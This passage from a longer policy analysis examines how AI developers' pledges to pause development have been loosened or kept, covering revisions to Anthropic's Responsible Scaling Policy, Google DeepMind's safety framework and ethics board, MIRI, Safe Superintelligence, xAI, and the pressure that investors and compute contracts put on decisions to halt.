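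Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic added that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't depend on anything discovered since the standard was written. It also leaves out the fact that anyone who steals a model can run it without safeguards.

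The timing was worse, because Anthropic relaxed the standard days before having to meet it. On 14 May all of its models were still at level 2, and it activated its level 3 safeguards later that month. It announced no substitute protection against insiders, and the change only loosened the standard. Anthropic may well have been right that the added risk was slight. Still, this looks more like erosion of the commitment than learning, and the same argument would have been more convincing a year earlier.

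### What replaced the pause

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, went much further. It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy compares the two for each dangerous ability, and they differ most for AI that can automate AI research. For such AI, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish what it finds. The company said it would follow the industry recommendations where it could, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

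Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it is about to miss it. It has met some of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the deadline, after comparing it with the results of its reward programme for outside testers. This is useful evidence that nonbinding goals can get work done, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop, since building a better testing tool does not require anyone to give up a model.

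The other main addition is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the dangers Anthropic's models pose, the safeguards in place, and whether the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development continues. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

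Outsiders must review one of these reports if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that the public cannot judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements. They can recommend ways to reduce the risk but cannot order a halt.

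What remains of the promise to stop is in an appendix about competitors, which has three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic undertakes | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead: it has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
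| Competitors have strong safety measures: there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling: a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

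In the first two scenarios the delay covers development as well as release, so Anthropic could still have to halt training. But suppose two companies are close behind it, one careful and one careless. Anthropic's lead is too small for the first scenario, and the careless company rules out the second. Anthropic would then be allowed to continue development, although this is the kind of race that most worried its founders. The 2023 promise would have required a halt if the safeguards were not ready, whether or not a halt would have done any good.

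Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic must do when it is unsure. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to assume its model was dangerous if it could not tell. Under version 3.0, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret plans and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

### Anthropic's reasons

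In February 2026, Anthropic credited its old policy, the RSP, with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The problems arose at the policy's higher safety levels.

Part of the problem was ambiguity, and Anthropic gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. Laboratory trials with real people might have settled the matter, but they took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Another part was the difficulty of providing the safeguards. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to withstand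 the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it chose the more honest course of admitting the problem.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was giving up its promise because of a problem it expected to face.

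Such a forecast is weak evidence of learning. The problem with the tests was a real discovery, but a vague test is a reason to write a better one or let somebody else judge the result. It does not justify dropping the requirement to pause when the danger is clear.

Anthropic could fairly reply that it made the change before reaching the higher levels, though not long before. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the first of two thresholds for automated research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the model was under control. Anthropic had not yet reached the second, which called for protection against theft by states. The replacements are real, and stricter on disclosure than the old rules, but they help people see a danger where the old rule required the company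 to stop. Because the RSP lets Anthropic's own board make changes in consultation with the trust, nobody outside the company's structure had to agree. The new approach to testing can be seen as learning, but the loss of the pause is erosion, even though Anthropic made the change in public and explained it at length.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics objected most strongly to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. Some say Anthropic staff had told them the policy was binding, and that they had supported or defended the company on that understanding. Mowshowitz made a related complaint, that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

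On the day of the rewrite, a member of Anthropic's staff replied in detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The staff member pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and that the policy had always warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But the staff member conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Defenders add that a voluntary policy can do good without being ironclad, for example by trying out safeguards that governments later make compulsory.

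The reply is right that Anthropic had the power to amend the RSP. In the first version, Anthropic promised periodic updates and a formal process for making them, so anyone who read it closely would have known the text could change. Private assurances from employees don't limit that power, because an employee cannot commit the board.

The critics still had better evidence than hallway conversations. The same 2023 document called the level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In context, this may have meant only that they would be hard to meet and would actually restrict the company, but readers understandably took it as a commitment. The footnote about rivals' models also gave them reason not to expect the kind of exception Anthropic later made. Anthropic also benefited from its reputation. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible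 practice, and that he asked them to tell this to the companies they had turned down. The flood plain example predicts that once people have acted on a promise, its author has less reason to keep it.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke its promise by training when the old RSP required a pause. It put the level 3 safeguards in place when it could no longer rule out the need for them, then publicly withdrew the rest of the promise before it had to meet the hardest part. People who relied on the promise still have a legitimate grievance, because the ability to withdraw it was most useful to Anthropic in the very circumstances that worried them.

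### The later versions

Within six weeks of the rewrite, Anthropic issued version 3.1, partly because readers had found two passages unclear. The new version stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the competitor scenarios. A company doesn't need a policy to be free to pause, so the revision allowed for a pause but didn't restore any duty to do so.

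The other clarification concerned the threshold for automated research, which now matters a lot because a model must cross it to count as highly capable. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as before and get three times as much out of each unit, so that progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that speed, they would make two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

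In July 2026, version 3.4 made the second route harder. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress it has seen without that help, measured over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration if it continues, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic explained that overall progress might be steady if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, and it did not want to count that as the start of runaway self-improvement. The change is a sensible clarification of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic also raised the threshold when its models were already close to it.

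In the autumn it became clear how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

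Some revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the trust a say over outside reviews, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction. Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to stand in for scarce experts, where before it only had to give significant help, but the weapon need only be as deadly as COVID-19, whereas the earlier text specified something far worse.

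### The prospectus and the listing-day statement

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that this had already happened. These admissions damage any plan to slow down at the right moment, because a company that notices an acceleration late will also respond to it late.

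On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast counts in Anthropic's favour, because the evidence tends to arrive late. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

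The competitor scenarios probably do not require Anthropic to delay. As the leader, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a comparable model, which is hard to imagine two months after OpenAI released Astra. Under the second scenario, it would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model, or soon to have one, had its risks under control. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling, though the two definitions do not match exactly. Before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold, Anthropic would have needed at least security against theft by states. This is the first time the difference between the old promise and the new one has had a practical effect.

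Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, nine days after the announcement. Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), would not let business or political pressure set the pace. In a television interview that day, reported by Huamani, he compared AI's help with research to a car that can do 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60. He suggested that Anthropic might drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build the model properly.

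The statement does not restore the 2023 promise. It improves on the current policy in one respect, because Amodei attached no condition about competitors. But he gave no trigger, test or minimum delay, so Anthropic's leaders decide what "necessary" means. He also announced no change to the RSP, which still allows the company to continue in most races with competitors. A fuller policy may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has set a date for a framework on the speed of development.

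Amodei came closer to naming a stopping condition on 30 November, the same day Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that AI could be built safely. He wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Under that condition, Anthropic's leaders would have to conclude that safe AI was impossible before they stopped, whereas in 2023 the company had promised to pause unless its safeguards were ready.

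## Did other founding designs protect the condition better?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own conditions for stopping and kept the power to rewrite them. Some other founders tried to give their conditions more protection. DeepMind's founders made theirs a term of the company's sale. The Singularity Institute relied on donations and had no customers to lose, and Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

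| Part of the promise | DeepMind's sale terms (2014, as reported) | Singularity Institute (early 2000s) | Safe Superintelligence (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The laboratory builds AGI, or a military customer wants its technology | Nobody has a design that would keep a self-improving AI friendly | Safety falls behind the AI's abilities |
| Test | None known | The researchers' own judgement of the theory | None published |
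| Action | An ethics board takes control of the AGI; Google refuses the military work | Do not build the AI | Release nothing before a safe superintelligence; no stated duty to halt training |
| Decider | The ethics board, whose members were secret | The institute, in practice Yudkowsky | The founders |
| Amendment rule | Not public | The charity could change its own plans | None published |
| Cost of breaking | Not public | Donors' support | Reputation with staff and investors |

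### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017) reports that Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal. Google reportedly also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Later press reports described an agreement that would put the board in control of any AGI the laboratory built. As written, this was stronger than anything OpenAI or Anthropic promised, because it bound the buyer and gave the decision to a separate body. The founders also negotiated it before the sale, while they could still refuse to sell.

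The board's weakness was its secrecy. Google did not announce it, and the public learned of it through a leak to a technology news site. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) could only guess whether DeepMind wanted a basic precaution or a last-ditch defence against human extinction. For years DeepMind refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had met, so the public could not tell if it had stopped meeting. Later accounts describe a single meeting in 2015, hosted by Elon Musk at his rocket company SpaceX. A few months later Musk helped to found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google, which shows that an outside judge may have ambitions of his own.

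DeepMind's leaders then tried to win legal independence. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. By then the founders had little to bargain with, because Alphabet owned the laboratory and was paying for its losses, which had reached £477 million in 2019. Singh added that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board can give useful advice, but it is unlikely to stop something Google wants to do. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

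### The weapons pledge

Google's public promise on weapons followed protests in 2018, by staff and others, against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles limited how AI could be used and never obliged Google to stop building it. But in them Google publicly promised something close to what DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained in private.

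Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) found that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had disappeared from the page. The new text promises due diligence to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of law and human rights. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights almost meaningless. That is harsh, but Google can now carry out due diligence and then take a contract that the old wording did not allow.

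DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, defended the change in a post written with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They cited "global competition" for leadership in AI and a more complicated geopolitical landscape, as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported, and argued that democracies should lead. A changed view of the world could be a sincere reason to work with armies. But competition mainly increases what a company loses by refusing, and Google did not replace the pledge with a comparable limit, so the change looks more like erosion than learning. Hassabis was also one of the people who had sold DeepMind on the reported condition, and his support for the change shows that a founder who stays on as an executive cannot be relied on to enforce the founding terms against his employer.

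In May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher who had fought the deal inside the company, resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The published wording had changed in 2025, so Hassabis may have meant the principles as they stood after that. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement broke the 2014 terms, because neither company has published them.

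### How Google DeepMind now words a duty to stop

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to a stopping condition is in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Even version 1.0, from May 2024, gave the company an alternative to stopping when a model neared such a level before its safeguards were ready. The company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add other protocols, such as more precise tests.

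In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that its response "may involve" a hold. It published that version on the day Google dropped its weapons pledge. The sentence about a hold no longer appears in version 3.0 (September 2025) or version 3.1 (April 2026), which was still the latest on the company's own list in July 2026.

The remaining rule is about acceptable risk. Once a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind will accept the risk of developing it further if the model is secure enough against theft. Presumably work must stop if it isn't, though the company does not spell this out. The company can pass this test by reaching the security level it recommends, matching the security other developers give to similar models, or deciding that the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks. If every rival guards its models badly, bad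 security may be enough. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before outside release and, for some dangers, before risky uses inside the company, so they don't affect training.

Google DeepMind also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2024 the threshold covered any model that could speed up research a great deal, with a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. In February 2025 the example became a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Since September 2025 the threshold has included no number and has covered only models that have already caused a substantial acceleration, so it takes effect only after the event it is supposed to catch. The company sets alert thresholds to give earlier warning, but it describes them as only marginally earlier.

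Some of Google DeepMind's 2026 changes were stricter. In version 3.1 the company removed the words "for example", which had introduced its conditions for acceptable risk in version 3.0 and made them look optional. It also added lower warning levels and asked for more protection against insiders, the opposite of what Anthropic had done a year earlier. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower levels and stronger security but found the new section on governance thin. In 2025 Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but in 2026 it mentioned only "the appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind therefore has a weaker written duty to halt than OpenAI, and it never made one as firm as Anthropic's promise of 2023.

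### An institute that gave up building

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. They meant to quickly build an AI that could improve itself. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be moral. He soon gave up that assumption, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that the designers would have to make the machine's goals safe on purpose. From then on, the institute planned to build an AI only if its design would keep it friendly as it rewrote itself.

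The institute gradually gave the safety condition priority over its plan to build AI. It found that it could not state precisely what a safe design would need, and it spent more and more of its time on the mathematics of that problem. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In 2018 it began to keep most new research private by default, partly to avoid helping others build dangerous systems. Its leaders said in 2020 that their main research push had largely failed.

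In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban on building superintelligence. MIRI, which was founded to build superintelligence, now opposed anyone building it with present methods, for much the same reason it had given in 2001.

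MIRI's circumstances made this easier. It never had more than a few dozen staff, and it had no customers, shareholders or large computers. Its donors mostly gave because they feared unsafe AI, so it would have risked losing income by dropping the safety condition, but not by dropping the plan to build. Like the young laboratory in the invented example, MIRI stood to lose more by breaking its promise than by stopping. The difference was probably even larger for MIRI because it had so little to shut down.

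Starting as a small nonprofit with donors and no product can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also began that way and grew into one of the largest developers in the world. One difference is that OpenAI's leaders came to believe that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power, which meant raising enormous sums of money. Yudkowsky believed that the missing piece was theory, which a few mathematicians can work on with donations. Another difference is that Yudkowsky, who set the condition, stayed and kept arguing for it.

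MIRI also gave up far less than a laboratory that shelves a working model. The institute never came close to being able to build a powerful AI, so it probably could not have completed the project it abandoned. Stopping also did little to slow anyone else. Peter Thiel, who had funded the institute and spoken at its 2009 conference, put up £1.4 million of an early £2 million for DeepMind, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind's founders had met him through that conference.

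### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes their plan to go straight to a safe superintelligence, with no products before it and no short-term commercial pressure. The founders called this scaling in peace.

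SSI's design removes one reason not to halt, the loss of sales, which made up more than half of what a halt would cost the grown laboratory in the invented example. A company with nothing to sell would still lose $900 million in idle computers, salaries and lost research ground if it halted, against at most $300 million if it broke its word. SSI's plan also covered only release. It kept unfinished systems away from customers, but SSI published no circumstances in which it would stop training one, and no way for outsiders to check that safety was ahead of capabilities.

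SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion by March 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). By July 2026 the total had reached $7 billion, of which the company had announced only the first billion. It had no revenue, and 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer, so it had raised about $210 million per listed employee. A company with a small staff can therefore still have a lot of money at stake.

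Gross left in June 2025, about a year after he, Sutskever and Levy made the promise. He joined Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever, who was most closely identified with the promise, became chief executive, and Levy became president.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change. One reason was that the work could take a long time. The other was that people find it hard to prepare for powerful AI they have never seen, so he now put more weight on releasing it gradually. He added that even the original plan would have ended in a gradual release. The second reason is a good one, and it exposes a flaw in the original design, because a company that shows nobody its work until the end gets no warning from outsiders about what it has missed. But the first reason is only practical, and Sutskever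 offered no new safety condition to replace the old rule.

The chip maker Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest a reported $5 billion in SSI and to help increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that an investor, Gavin Baker, said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also reported on 26 August that a launch was expected soon. If Baker was right, and the model was not itself a superintelligence, SSI had given up its promise to release nothing before superintelligence. SSI could still keep its commitment to keep safety ahead after such a release, but without a published test, outsiders would have to take its word for it, and a tenfold increase in computing power makes the commitment harder to keep.

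### xAI and the limits of the comparison

Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal status that commits a company to a public benefit as well as to profit. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. It did not announce the change, which became public when CNBC reported it in August 2025. The status had never included a duty to stop, so xAI did not break a promise to stop by dropping it. But xAI's owners were able to give up the status, which suggests that a legal form protects a mission poorly if the people it restrains can choose to leave it.

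| Organisation | Main source of money | Products | What became of the founding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google | Technology for Google's services | The board dropped out of sight; Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Donors | None | It gave up building and now asks everyone to stop |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | None before August 2026 | The founder loosened the plan to release nothing; the aim of keeping safety ahead remains |
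| xAI | Investors | The chatbot Grok | It dropped its benefit-corporation status |

MIRI kept its condition best, but four organisations are too few to show how often a design works. If only one organisation tries a design that fails half the time, the design still has an even chance of surviving there. The founders also chose their designs based on their beliefs. Yudkowsky's conviction that unsafe AI would be fatal may have both kept MIRI small and preserved its condition. If so, a less worried founder who copied the structure would get little protection from it. The organisations differed in size, funding, products and leadership all at once, so nobody can separate the effects of each.

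Such cases are better evidence that a safeguard is insufficient than that it works. OpenAI's history shows that starting small, with donors and no product, is not enough to keep an organisation that way. DeepMind's shows that a separate board is not enough if its members and powers are secret. Sutskever's change of mind shows that a company can reconsider its founding plan before it has any customers. The comparison covers only people who founded companies, so it leaves out anyone who considered starting an AI company, judged it too dangerous and did something else. Those people may have kept their condition better than anyone in the table.

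## Do investors change the condition?

MIRI could keep its condition partly because it never needed much money. A developer of frontier models needs a great deal, and its funders and suppliers can in several ways put pressure on it to break a promise to stop. Shareholders can vote or take seats on the board. Investors can write terms into a contract or refuse to join the next round. A cloud company can supply computers that the developer cannot get elsewhere. The developer may also commit to spending that only new revenue will cover, which puts it under pressure even if no investor ever mentions safety.

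Voting rights may be the least important source of an investor's influence. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft's power came from what it could offer OpenAI's people and from the computers OpenAI ran on. An owner with full control has less need for such tactics. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, ended talks with DeepMind's founders about independence.

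### OpenAI's capped profits

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company that could take investment, and limited what the investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If an investor put in I, and an ordinary stake of that size would have paid V, the investor received

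min(V, 100 × I).

Suppose an investor put in $10 million, which gives a cap of $1 billion. The table shows what that investor would lose if a halt cut the stake's value in half.

| Value of the stake without a halt | Value after a halt | Loss with the cap | Loss without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| $1.5 billion | $750 million | $250 million | $750 million |
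| $4 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

OpenAI's cap on investor returns removed investors' financial reason to object to a halt only once they had reached the cap, which required OpenAI to succeed enormously. Until then, they had the same reasons to object as any other shareholders. The design still made sense for the case the founders worried about most, since a company close to building AGI might well have passed the cap. But OpenAI reportedly agreed later to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would weaken this protection by doubling the cap in under four years.

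OpenAI's terms for these investors may have protected the mission more than the cap on their returns did. OpenAI told them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation and said that the principles in its Charter came before any duty to make a profit. Those principles include the promise to help a careful rival, so the first investors had accepted in writing that OpenAI might do so at their expense.

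### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. Its licence covered only what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies", and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This clause let the nonprofit keep its most powerful system off the market without breaking a promise to its largest investor, but it did not require anyone to stop building. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through OpenAI's announcements and press reports.

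| Date | What decided Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The licence covers technology that falls short of AGI |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI means systems able to earn the maximum profits owing to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Both companies announce that the definition and process remain the same |
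| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it until 2030, whatever the technology can do |

The 2023 definition was based on how much profit AI systems could earn instead of what they could do. This suited a contract, because accountants can count profits, but it was a poor fit for a developer that wanted to hold back a dangerous system. If OpenAI had kept such a system in the laboratory, it would have struggled to prove that a product with no sales could earn $100 billion.

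The panel of October 2025 was better because it left the final judgement to neither company. The Charter's promise to help a rival has never had an outside judge. But the panel was to rule only on commercial rights, and the arrangement lasted six months.

Willison concluded from the April 2026 terms that the clause was dead. Its end helps safety in one way, because OpenAI had stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it, and neither now has that reason to distort the definition. But Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's revenue no longer depends on whether the technology has become too important to sell in the ordinary way.

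### Money that depended on a new structure

The clearest case of investors changing an AI company's founding terms began in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The new investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company, with no cap on investors' returns, within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. It disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

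Missing that deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months early. Investors now hold ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose as well as duties to its shareholders. If a halt cut the $4 billion stake in the example above in half, the investor would now lose $2 billion instead of nothing.

The investors changed who would gain if OpenAI kept building, but they did not change its written conditions for stopping. The published accounts of the two funding rounds do not mention the Charter's promise or the Preparedness Framework. In May 2025, after talks with two state attorneys general, OpenAI abandoned the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The investors might have wanted that change, but OpenAI received the money without it.

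### Anthropic's shares without votes

Anthropic gave its investors less power to demand such a change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that have no votes except where the law requires them. If a partner sells these shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become ordinary shares with one vote each. The buyers still could not outvote the founders' company on general matters, where it holds 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the directors.

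Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both supply its computers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion even if it leaves the capacity unused. Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. A supplier on which a company depends this heavily can influence it without voting rights.

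If Anthropic stopped training, a cloud company still owed its fee under these contracts would lose little as a supplier, as long as Anthropic could pay, but it would lose as a shareholder. There is no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has pressed Anthropic to train or release a model against its judgement.

### Bills that fall due during a halt

Anthropic's total obligations are larger than those three contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the cloud commitments alone equal about seven years of revenue.

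Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would also make a pause easier to withstand.

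A bill that a company must pay whether or not it halts can make halting unaffordable, even though it adds nothing to the cost of halting. Suppose a company owes $60 billion for computers next year, and would collect $70 billion from customers if it kept training but $50 billion if it halted. Halting would cost it $20 billion with or without the bill. With $30 billion in the bank, it could halt and still pay the bill, but with only $5 billion it would default. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and put its access to computers at risk.

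Much of this computing power is for building new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, four times what it spent on serving customers. During a training halt, it could use some of that computing power for safety research, or to serve customers if there were enough demand. Anthropic would still pay for the rest, which would sit idle.

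### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic first filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June 2026. The prospectus it published in October warned buyers that safety could cost them money, and that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) highlighted a delay that had already happened, when the company put off training a new base model while it strengthened its defences against theft. Shareholders who bought after reading the prospectus can hardly claim that a delay surprised them.

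But in the same prospectus, Anthropic ties its success to having the best models and concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. That fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February. Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, but experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit.

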